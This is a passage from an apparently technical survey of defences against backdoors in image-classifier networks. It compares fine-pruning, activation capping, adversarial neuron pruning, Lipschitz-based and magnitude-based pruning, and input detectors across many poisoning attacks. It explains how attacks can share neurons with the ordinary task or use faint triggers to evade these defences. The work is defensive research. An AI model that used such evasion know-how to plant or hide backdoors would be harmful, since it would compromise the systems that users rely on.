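Ranking neurons by average activation can also remove ones that matter to a few clean inputs. The face-recognition data described below covers 1,283 people. If all of them appear equally often, a neuron with an activation of 10 for one person and zero for everyone else has an average of about 0.008, so it would be pruned early. Misclassifying every image of that person would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Pruning could in principle do this to about 50 people and stay within a 4-point limit on lost accuracy, so a defender should check accuracy for each class as well as overall.

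### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues reproduced three attacks from earlier work and pruned each network until its clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A particular pair of sunglasses | A noise pattern added to the recording | A Post-it note on the sign |
| Wrong answer | One chosen person | The next digit up (0 after 9) | Either of the two other classes |
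| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster R-CNN |
| Poisoned training data | Pictures of 180 of the 1,283 people | 300 recordings, added to 3,000 clean ones | A triggered copy of every training picture |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success before pruning | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Attack success after pruning | 0% | 13% | 35% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher starting rates for two of the attacks, 100% for faces and 99.1% or 99.2% for traffic signs.)

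In each network, the backdoor failed quite suddenly once the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. That is about 174 to 210 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of the speech and traffic-sign networks. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so most of the layer was evidently not needed for clean inputs. This fits the idea of spare capacity, but it doesn't show that the backdoor had to use that capacity.

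Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks immune to the backdoor, but that description fits only the face network. The speech network still gave the attacker's answer for about one triggered recording in eight, and a network without a backdoor that gets 99% of digits right would very rarely make that particular mistake.

The traffic-sign attack is untargeted, so its success rate is instead the share of clean accuracy that the network loses when the trigger is present. At a rate of 35%, the pruned network still lost about a third of its accuracy when the note was on the sign. Some of this loss could occur without a backdoor, because a note can also make a clean network misread a sign, so even a perfect repair might not bring the rate to zero. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, a yellow sticker reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, which is a success rate of about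 9% by this definition, still far below the pruned network's 35%.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor needs its own neurons. Acting as an attacker who fully controls training, they produced three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input. The three networks' clean accuracy was within 3 points of the earlier ones, so a user would have had little reason to reject them. The attack success rate was practically unchanged for faces and speech and fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs.

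Pruning no longer worked. In the face network, the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Reducing the speech attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell but attack success remained high.

These networks refute the claim that a backdoor must use separate neurons. A ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so a network can represent the trigger by how strongly a neuron responds, as with neuron D. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, and then there might be no trigger-only neuron to remove.

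The claim may not usually hold even when an attacker makes no effort to hide the backdoor. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* points out that nothing in standard training should make a network reserve neurons for the backdoor alone. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) kept the same sunglasses trigger, varied only ordinary training settings, and found shared neurons. Fine-pruning then lowered the ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Garg had helped develop fine-pruning, so he had no obvious reason to understate how well it works.

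### Why clean training leaves dormant neurons alone

A defender with more computing power can fine-tune the network, or continue training it on clean data, usually in small steps. Liu and colleagues could fine-tune AlexNet in less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. If the clean data never contains the trigger, one might expect the network to gradually forget the trigger.

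They argue that this fails when the backdoor sits in dormant neurons. Let a neuron's output be a = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input from the previous layer, w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias. Let v be the weight through which the neuron contributes to a sum s in the next layer. For a loss L, the gradients on one input are

- ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a)·x if w·x + b is positive, and zero if it is negative;
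- ∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s)·a.

A dormant neuron has a = 0 and a negative w·x + b, so both gradients are zero. If the neuron is dormant on every clean input, gradient descent on clean data changes neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights. A triggered input then activates it as before.

Fine-tuning usually doesn't meet these conditions exactly. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at each step (weight decay), including those of dormant neurons. Fine-tuning can also change the earlier layers, which changes the neuron's input x. And a neuron whose average is close to zero but not exactly zero, like B in the toy layer, still gets small updates. The backdoor should therefore fade slowly rather than last indefinitely.

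The Swedish traffic-sign experiment doesn't test this prediction, because Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed when they retrained their network for those signs. Retraining therefore couldn't remove the trigger neurons in those layers.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the gradients directly. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network, backdoored with a blended trigger, on 5% of the clean training data for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and not noticeably smaller for those most closely linked to the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network already fitted the clean data so well that little error was left to correct. They measured the gradients only on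 the first batch of pictures, so the neurons' gradients could have diverged later. Still, their result shows that fine-tuning can fail for a reason unrelated to dormancy.

### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

In fine-pruning, the defender prunes the network and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. If the backdoor has its own neurons, pruning should remove them, and fine-tuning restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning. If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, pruning misses it, but clean inputs activate those neurons, so fine-tuning can change their weights.

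The table shows how well the attacks worked, with clean accuracy in brackets. "Ordinary" refers to the original attacks, and "shared" refers to the networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Faces, shared | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
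| Speech, ordinary | 77% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2% (98.8%) |
| Speech, shared | 78% (98.8%) | 52% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
| Traffic signs, shared | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against every backdoor and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign networks became more accurate. This is a good result for a few minutes of computing, the time fine-tuning took to converge on the high-end graphics cards in these experiments.

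The results fit the explanation less well. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, even though Liu and colleagues show that network's trigger neurons as clearly dormant on clean faces. By the gradient argument, most of the backdoor should have survived, and they don't explain why it didn't. Perhaps the neurons were slightly active on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed the earlier layers enough that the sunglasses no longer activated them.

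In the speech network, fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the shared backdoor than against the ordinary one, leaving attack success rates of 52% and 43.5% respectively. It should have worked better, since clean recordings activate the neurons that the shared backdoor uses. Only the traffic-sign networks show the expected improvement.

Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against shared backdoors. That is true for face recognition and roughly true for traffic signs, but in speech recognition the attack still succeeds 52% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. Pruning must have helped there, even though it should have removed only neurons that play no part in the backdoor. They suggest that pruning leaves the backdoor concentrated in a small number of neurons on which fine-tuning can act. This might explain the speech result,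 but they don't test it.

They also treat the choice of defence as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success. In the speech experiment, fine-pruning scores 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the shared one, while fine-tuning scores 0.555 and 0.468. Fine-pruning is therefore the better defence against either attack. The same holds for traffic signs. For faces, the scores differ by at most 0.001, so a defender could skip the pruning.

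Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning will always work. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and there might be a good solution for clean data nearby that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because it would amount to retraining from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed. All their networks were convolutional and used ReLU, so the results may not carry over to other designs. Later tests on other attacks have been far less encouraging. In one, which Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report in *TARE*, fine-pruning and two related repairs together removed a backdoor in only 1 of 69 attempts.

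### Repair without a diagnosis

Fine-pruning can't establish whether a network had a backdoor, because clean networks contain dormant neurons too. Researchers pruned these neurons to save computing time long before anyone did so for security. A defender who removes three quarters of a layer without losing accuracy has learned only that the layer was larger than necessary. Deciding whether to trust the supplier requires a separate test, such as MM-BD.

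The change in clean accuracy after fine-pruning doesn't reveal a backdoor either. Xu and colleagues fine-pruned CIFAR-10 networks trained with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant a working backdoor. These networks lost an average of 1.05 points of clean accuracy, while the figures for networks with a working BadNets backdoor imply a gain of about 0.2 points. But when the nearly clean networks were trained with a learning rate that never decreased, fine-pruning raised their accuracy by 1.95 points. They had started out less accurate, so further training helped them whether or not they had a backdoor.

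A cautious user could fine-prune every downloaded network, but this would also lower the accuracy of networks that have no backdoor. The size of the drop depends heavily on how much clean data is available. In a separate set of networks without backdoors, Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

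## Why backdoors survive dormant-neuron pruning, and which neurons later methods target

Wang and colleagues retested fine-pruning on the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks they had built for MM-BD. They used 500 clean images per class, pruned neurons until the loss of accuracy reached a set limit, and then fine-tuned. Before fine-pruning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was between 91% and 99.9%, depending on the trigger. The table shows the ASR after fine-pruning, with the standard deviation across networks after the ±.

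| Trigger | ASR left, one source class | ASR left, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 31.9% ± 44.1 | 52.4% ± 45.2 |
| One pixel | 61.1% ± 36.2 | 71.6% ± 33.8 |
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 86.7% ± 21.9 | 89.5% ± 17.2 |
| Single-colour patch | 89.2% ± 11.6 | 86.9% ± 13.9 |
| Blended patch | 65.4% ± 32.3 | 75.5% ± 27.9 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but most of the backdoors still worked. For the chessboard with one source class, the spread is close to 47, which is about the largest possible for percentages that average 31.9. Some networks must therefore have lost nearly the whole backdoor while others kept nearly all of it. A defender can't tell which kind they have without triggered inputs.

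Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-pruning failed because networks may not reserve any neurons for the backdoor alone. The results are consistent with that explanation. But they were comparing fine-pruning with their own repair method, and a repair method's settings can matter as much as the idea behind it.

### Four tests of the same repair

Three other papers, each proposing its own repair, also tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang (2021) used 500 clean images in total in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, a tenth as many as Wang and colleagues used. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), who had all worked on MM-BD, compared fine-pruning with an improved version of their earlier repair in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) also used 500 clean images in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*.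 The table gives the ASR that remained in each test.

| Attack | Wu and Wang | Wang and colleagues, nine source classes | Wang, Miller and Kesidis | Li, Jiang and Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 25.3% |
| Blended | 65.4% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Clean-label | 3.4% | not tested | 13.8% | 36.4% |
| Input-aware | 20.7% | not tested | 4.1% | 39.0% |
| WaNet | not tested | not tested | 0.4% | 69.7% |

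Fine-pruning did poorly against blended triggers in all four tests, but almost all the other findings differ between tests. A shortage of clean data can't explain the gap for BadNets, because Wu and Wang got a much better result than Wang and colleagues with far less clean data.

Fine-tuning may explain part of the gap. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning alone cut the ASR of BadNets from nearly 100% to 11.7%, and to 3.0% with a larger learning rate. The larger rate also lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7 points across their six attacks. If fine-tuning can lower ASR this much without pruning, a low ASR after fine-pruning is weak evidence that the pruned neurons contained the backdoor.

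The WaNet results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that backdoors use separate neurons. A fixed patch, as in BadNets, should be the easiest trigger to encode in a few separate neurons, so fine-pruning should work better against BadNets than against WaNet. Li, Jiang and Yi found that it did, but Wang, Miller and Kesidis found the reverse by a wide margin.

### Capping each neuron's activation

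Low activation on clean data and abnormally high activation on triggered data are both possible signs of a backdoor neuron, but a neuron often shows only one of them. In the invented five-neuron layer from the pruning example, neuron A was dormant but had no part in the backdoor, while neuron D contributed to it and had an average activation of 1.5 on clean inputs and 3.5 on triggered ones.

A defender has no triggered inputs to check for the second sign, but can cap each neuron at the activation needed for clean inputs. If D's activation never exceeds 2 on clean images, capping it at 2 leaves every clean prediction unchanged and lowers D's average activation on triggered inputs by at least 1.5.

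Wang and colleagues call their version of this MM-BM (maximum-margin-based backdoor mitigation). It replaces each activation σ with min(σ, z), where z is the neuron's cap. The aim is to make the caps as small as possible while the network still classifies at least 95% of a small clean set D correctly. In practice, MM-BM adjusts the caps by gradient descent to minimise

(1 / (|D|·K)) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_c [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σ_l ‖z_l‖.

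Here g_c and ḡ_c are the logits for class c before and after capping, K is the number of classes, and z_l is the list of caps in layer l. The first term keeps the logits for clean images the same, and the second lowers the caps. The weight λ increases while accuracy is at least 95% and decreases otherwise. Matching all the logits uses more information from each image than matching its label would, and it does not push the network to become more confident about the few images available. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a filter share one cap. Wang and colleagues capped only three layers near the input.

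With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced the ASR of BadNets with nine source classes from 99.9% to 1.8%. The average ASR was at most 12.2% for every trigger except the chessboard. Clean accuracy fell from about 91% to between 87.2% and 90.8%. With 500 images per class, the ASR was at most 2.4%, again excluding the chessboard.

MM-BM failed against the chessboard trigger with 20 images per class, leaving an ASR of 99.4% for one source class and 99.5% for nine. With 500 images per class, more than half of the attacks still worked on average. To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted the caps again using triggered images labelled as the target class. These caps show how strongly each neuron has to respond for the backdoor to work. For BadNets, some first-layer neurons had to respond much more strongly than the clean caps allowed, but for the chessboard the two sets of caps were nearly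 the same. The network seems to detect this very faint trigger through moderate changes in many neurons.

Fine-pruning did better against the chessboard trigger than against any other. Neuron dormancy is unlikely to explain this if the backdoor is spread over so many neurons. The fine-tuning step may be mostly responsible, since Neural Attention Distillation, another repair based on fine-tuning, left an ASR of only about 3%. That method fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to imitate the copy's activations. It also lowered clean accuracy on these networks to between 81% and 83%.

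MM-BM doesn't need to know the target class, so it also worked when every class was a target, a setting that defeats MM-BD's p-value. The ASR there was 1.7% after mitigation. Wang and colleagues also applied the caps to networks from one of the attacks they designed to evade MM-BD, which reduced the average ASR to 2.3%. Evidently, a backdoor can lose its abnormal margin and still depend on unusually strong activations.

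The caps block the backdoor but leave the weights that produce it in the network, so it would return if someone copied the weights without the caps. Further training could also weaken the protection, because it changes the activations for which MM-BM set the caps.

### Penalising the margin itself

MM-BM was meant to complement a detector that looks for large margins, but nothing in its objective directly reduces a margin. Wang, Miller and Kesidis added such a term. Their method, maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC), keeps the term that matches clean logits and replaces the penalty on the caps with

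λ · (1/K) Σ_c (1/J) Σ_j m_c(x_cj),

where m_c(x) is the margin of class c on input x in the capped network, and x_c1, …, x_cJ are inputs that give the class a large margin. MMAC finds these inputs by gradient ascent from random starts, as MM-BD does, with J set to 50. It then adjusts the caps to shrink the margins on them, searches again with the new caps, and continues for up to 300 rounds. Averaging over many inputs matters because lowering the single largest margin could leave others almost as large.

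They also ran the original and capped networks side by side, in an extension called MMDF (maximum-margin defense framework). MMDF treats an input as triggered if the two networks' predictions differ or the difference in their confidence is unusual, then gives a corrected prediction. The next table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class.

| Attack | No repair | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
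|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| BadNets | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.01% |

Penalising the margin helped a great deal against the chessboard attack, though results varied widely between networks (standard deviation 36.5 points). It helped somewhat against WaNet. The plain caps were already enough against the other four attacks.

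Even with a low ASR, a model can misclassify many triggered pictures. With MMDF, almost no pictures carrying the nearly invisible chessboard trigger ended up in the target class, but only 67% received their correct label, compared with 89% of clean pictures. Routine use of these methods would also reduce accuracy on networks without a backdoor, where MMAC lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and MMDF by 2.4.

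Wang, Miller and Kesidis also tested whether caps could correct over-fitting that has nothing to do with an attacker. They trained networks on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had up to 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. Such networks predict the common classes too often. MMAC didn't help, and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.6% in one of the most unbalanced cases. MMAC is designed to keep the logits for clean pictures the same, but in these networks those logits already favor the common classes too much.

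They therefore replaced the logit-matching term with the ordinary classification loss on a small balanced set of 50 pictures per class. This version, MMOM (maximum-margin overfitting mitigation), raised accuracy in the same case to 81.0%, close to the 82.5% reached by a method that requires control of the whole training process and knowledge of the class sizes. It also improved a network trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200, from 75.1% to 82.8%. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points in one severely unbalanced case, where the rare classes had only five training pictures each and the network had learned too little about them for caps to help.

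Accuracy was still 80.1% with the margin penalty removed (λ = 0), so most of the improvement must have come from fitting the caps to balanced data. Wang, Miller and Kesidis describe backdoors and class imbalance as two kinds of over-fitting, and both can produce abnormally large margins. But repairing a backdoor requires preserving the network's behaviour on clean data, while correcting class imbalance requires changing it, so a defender can't choose between the repairs from a large margin alone.

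### Pruning neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights

Wu and Wang look for backdoor neurons by slightly disturbing the whole network. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to increase the loss on clean pictures as much as possible. They tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks, one clean, one backdoored with BadNets and one with the input-aware attack. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one, and most of their mistakes were pictures misclassified as the target class, because the disturbance had set off the backdoor without a trigger.

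They explain this by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs and that the disturbance activates them. For example, a neuron with a weighted input of 3 and a bias of −3.5 is dormant because the sum is −0.5. With ε at 0.4, the disturbance can raise the weighted input to 4.2 and the bias to −2.1, which gives an activation of 2.1. If the weighted input is 1 and the bias is −5, the highest sum it can produce is 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, so the neuron stays dormant unless changes in earlier layers alter its input. The disturbance therefore reveals dormant neurons only if they are fairly close to activating.

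Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide what to remove. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

min over m of [α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)],

where L is the loss on clean pictures, and w and b are the network's weights and biases. The first term keeps the network accurate, while the second rewards masks that keep it accurate under the worst disturbance. The inner search is only approximate, using a single gradient step. ANP then removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2. In networks with batch normalisation, it disturbs and masks that layer's scale and shift instead, because the normalisation would cancel changes to the weights.

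ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask. Wu and Wang think this is why 500 clean pictures are enough. With 500 pictures, ANP reduced the ASR to 4% or less for all six attacks they tried, and below 1% for five of them. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 2 points for fine-pruning in the same test. Against the blended trigger, where fine-pruning left an ASR of 65.4%, ANP removed 233 neurons, less than 5% of the total, without any fine-tuning.

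The disturbance is essential. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks for accuracy alone, the attack success rate stayed high. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons removed the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy, because the masks hadn't separated backdoor neurons from useful ones.

ANP doesn't require backdoor neurons to be dormant, despite the explanation its designers give. It would also remove a neuron like D if a small change to that neuron's weights were enough to make the model favour the target class, so ANP's success is not evidence for the separate-neurons claim.

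The method's sensitivity to its settings is a practical weakness. With ε at 0.1, searching more thoroughly for the worst disturbance, with ten gradient steps instead of one, lowered the ASR of the blended trigger from 65.2% to 0.9%. But with ε at the default of 0.4, the same change raised the ASR from 0.5% to 31.3%. Wu and Wang attribute the increase to the large disturbance making too many neurons look suspicious. More pruning can also raise the ASR. When they stopped optimising the masks after only 20 iterations, the ASR fell as they pruned but rose again once they had removed more than 10% of the neurons.

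Wu and Wang recommend that a defender who doesn't know the trigger choose the settings on a network with a known backdoor, such as BadNets. They report that the results carried over to the blended trigger.

### Pruning neurons that are sensitive to changes in the input

A trigger is usually a small change to a picture that has a large effect on the prediction. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that some channels must therefore be unusually sensitive to their input. The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

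‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. If a channel has a constant of 5, changing the picture by a distance of 0.1 can change the channel's output by at most 0.5.

Computing the exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel k in layer l, it is

‖w_k‖ · σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k holds the channel's weights and σ(W_i) is the most that layer i can stretch its input. ReLU adds nothing to the bound, since it never increases the distance between two values. All channels in the same layer share the factors from earlier layers, so only their own weights matter when comparing them. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights as a matrix and use its largest singular value, s_k, which is an approximation.

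Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) removes channel k if s_k > μ + u·d, where μ and d are the mean and standard deviation of s_k across the layer's channels and u is a setting. Suppose a layer has ten channels, nine with s_k = 1 and a tenth with s_k = 4. The mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so with u = 2 the threshold is 3.1, and CLP removes the tenth channel.

The method needs no pictures, clean or triggered, and takes very little computing. But the bound covers every possible change to the input, not only the trigger. A channel might have a high bound because it detects something useful, and a few channels can exceed the threshold even in a clean network. To support the criterion, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when a BadNets trigger was added to the picture. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the channels that changed most also tended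 to have high bounds. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that CLP still relies on the hypothesis that backdoor channels respond differently to clean and triggered data. CLP estimates that difference from the weights.

### Pruning large filters that the ordinary task doesn't need

Li, Jiang and Yi removed individual filters (a filter is the weights of one channel) and measured the change in loss on clean pictures and on triggered pictures with the target label. Across six attacks, including BadNets, the input-aware attack and WaNet, removing many of the filters increased both losses. These filters, which the paper calls hybrid filters, contribute to both clean classification and the backdoor, so the backdoor does not rely only on filters of its own.

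This is direct evidence against the separate-neurons claim at the level where fine-pruning works. Li, Jiang and Yi keep a version of the claim by assuming, without measuring it, that a hybrid filter contains smaller parts, some for the ordinary task and some for the backdoor. Even if they are right, a method that removes whole filters can't remove the backdoor parts without the others.

They also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important for clean pictures. Training with weight decay shrinks weights that do little to reduce the training loss, so a filter's size should roughly match its usefulness. A large filter that matters little for clean pictures is probably useful for something else.

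Their method, Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP), looks for such filters by choosing masks m_j between 0 and 1 that minimise

L(clean pictures) + λ Σ_j m_j ‖w_j‖,

where ‖w_j‖ is the size of filter j. Shrinking a large filter reduces the second term a lot. If the filter contributes little to clean accuracy, the first term hardly rises, so its mask goes towards zero.

This was enough for BadNets and WaNet, but not for some more advanced attacks, whose backdoor filters were small and looked like redundant ones. MNP therefore adds two steps. It trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean pictures while shrinking its weights, which reduces the ordinary filters faster than the backdoor ones. It then computes the masks on this copy. It also finds the filters in the original network that clean accuracy depends on and gives them a bonus that protects them from pruning. In the main experiments,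 MNP removed 30 filters from each network.

Li, Jiang and Yi compared the criteria on CIFAR-10, giving every method 500 clean images except CLP, which uses none. The table shows the remaining ASR for eight of their ten attacks. FC and DFST manipulate a network's internal features, and the paper classes LIRA as an adaptive attack.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | MNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
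| Blended | 76.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 36.4% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Input-aware | 39.0% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 69.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| FC | 98.0% | 77.4% | 65.9% | 1.9% |
| DFST | 80.8% | 19.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% |
| LIRA | 90.5% | 21.3% | 60.6% | 9.7% |
| Clean accuracy lost, average of ten attacks | 8.5 points | 3.0 points | 4.5 points | 0.7 points |

(The last row is calculated from the individual results. The paper gives a loss of 2.2 points for MNP, based on an average for the unrepaired networks that doesn't match the ten accuracies it lists.)

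All three newer criteria clearly beat dormancy, and they differ little on the five familiar attacks at the top of the table. CLP's results there are impressive for a method that uses no images. ANP and CLP do much worse against the bottom three attacks. MNP's lead is less certain, because its designers ran the comparison. They also tuned the rival methods for the best performance against the different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the average ASR over six attacks was 88.6% after fine-pruning, 16.4% after ANP, 21.4% after CLP and 4.5% after MNP.

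Li, Jiang and Yi found that MNP worked less well against BadNets attacks that used fewer poisoned pictures. With 5,000, MNP cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250, it cut the ASR from 99.1% to 10.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. When every class was a target, MNP reduced the ASR from 250 poisoned pictures only from 63.5% to 44.4%. MM-BD also missed more backdoors at low poisoning rates, so the backdoors that are hardest to detect may also be the hardest to remove.

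## How the over-fitting premise fares across attacks, training methods and datasets

When two papers disagree about a detector, they usually differ in network, trigger and poisoning rate at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Comparison is easier when one team runs several defences against many attacks. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) did this with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs of each. It proposes a rival detector and shares an author, Yiming Li, with SCALE-UP, but no one on the team had worked on STRIP or fine-pruning.

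Their version of fine-pruning removed the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy fell by about 10 points. They mention no fine-tuning afterwards, so this mainly tests the separate-neurons claim. STRIP tests the dominance and confidence claims together, while SCALE-UP tests only dominance because it only counts labels.

### Twelve attacks on one dataset

SIG is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a pattern of faint stripes across the image. TrojanNN generates a patch and fine-tunes a trained network to respond to it, while the "Trojan patch" attack uses such a patch in ordinary data poisoning. The "fine-tuned blend" attack fine-tunes a clean, trained network to respond to a blended trigger. SRA replaces a small part of a trained network with a sub-network that responds to the trigger, so it has no poisoning rate.

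| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | STRIP (AUROC) | SCALE-UP (AUROC) | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100.0% | 0.991 | 0.964 | 100.0% |
| Blended | 0.3% | 91.9% | 0.471 | 0.809 | 88.6% |
| Trojan patch | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.721 | 0.912 | 64.2% |
| Clean-label | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.847 | 0.963 | 87.4% |
| SIG | 2% | 82.7% | 0.403 | 0.696 | 58.3% |
| Input-aware | 0.3% | 99.1% | 0.852 | 0.960 | 86.1% |
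| ISSBA | 2% | 99.9% | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.7% | 0.498 | 0.663 | 2.6% |
| Bpp | 20% | 99.8% | 0.501 | 0.879 | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned blend | 20% | 99.5% | 0.918 | 0.896 | 95.8% |
| TrojanNN | 10% | 100.0% | 0.993 | 0.965 | 91.5% |
| SRA | none | 99.9% | 0.548 | 0.599 | 100.0% |

The two blended attacks use the same trigger, a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength, yet STRIP's AUROC was 0.471 for one and 0.918 for the other. An overlay dilutes the trigger equally in both cases, so dilution can't fully explain the gap. The network must also have learned the trigger more firmly in the second case, where the attacker altered 20% of the pictures instead of 0.3%. That attacker also started from an already trained network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the poisoning rate. More clean data barely helped STRIP against the first attack, where its AUROC was 0.425 with 100 clean pictures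 and 0.446 with 2,000.

A high poisoning rate isn't enough to make a trigger dominant. With Bpp, the attacker altered 20% of the pictures and the trigger worked almost every time, but STRIP did no better than chance. A high attack success rate (ASR) isn't enough either. SRA's trigger worked on 99.9% of pictures, but both detectors performed close to chance.

The thresholds that Xie and colleagues chose show what these figures mean in use. They counted every clean picture that a detector flagged as an error. STRIP, set to flag 10% of clean pictures, still let 48.7% of triggered pictures through to the target class on average. SCALE-UP let only 16.9% through but lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. (Xie and colleagues describe STRIP as flagging inputs with high entropy, which is the wrong way round and presumably a slip.)

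Pruning brought the ASR below 20% for only three attacks, ISSBA, WaNet and Bpp, none of which uses a fixed patch. BadNets kept an ASR of 100%. Wang, Miller and Kesidis had found the same reversal between BadNets and WaNet. The three attacks with a low ASR after pruning had higher poisoning rates than BadNets, but so did TrojanNN and the fine-tuned blend, which still worked. In SRA, the attacker installs neurons specifically for the trigger, but pruning left the backdoor intact. A backdoor can therefore have its own neurons that are not among the least active on clean pictures.

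Xie and colleagues' own detector separates the backdoor from ordinary recognition differently, by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. With a small learning rate, the copy lost roughly 50 points of clean accuracy while its ASR hardly changed. This happened with all twelve attacks, including BadNets, where pruning hadn't removed the backdoor. A larger learning rate destroyed both recognition and the backdoor. Two abilities can evidently share neurons and still differ in how easily further training disrupts them.

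To detect triggered inputs, they compare this copy, B, with a second copy, M′, which they fine-tune on correct labels to weaken the backdoor. If the original network assigns an input to class y, the basic score is

p_M′(y) / p_B(y),

where each p is the probability that a copy gives to y. Suppose a triggered picture gets 0.05 from M′ and 0.95 from B. Its score is about 0.05, which is suspicious. A clean picture with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 4.5. In practice, Xie and colleagues adjust the formula slightly because neither copy's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

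The detector's AUROC averaged 0.990 and was never below 0.961. For the blended trigger, it stayed at 0.989 or above at every poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%. These results are the paper's best evidence that backdoors leave some common trace, though the trace isn't dormancy. The detector also needs the model's weights and some clean data.

### Measuring dominance inside the network

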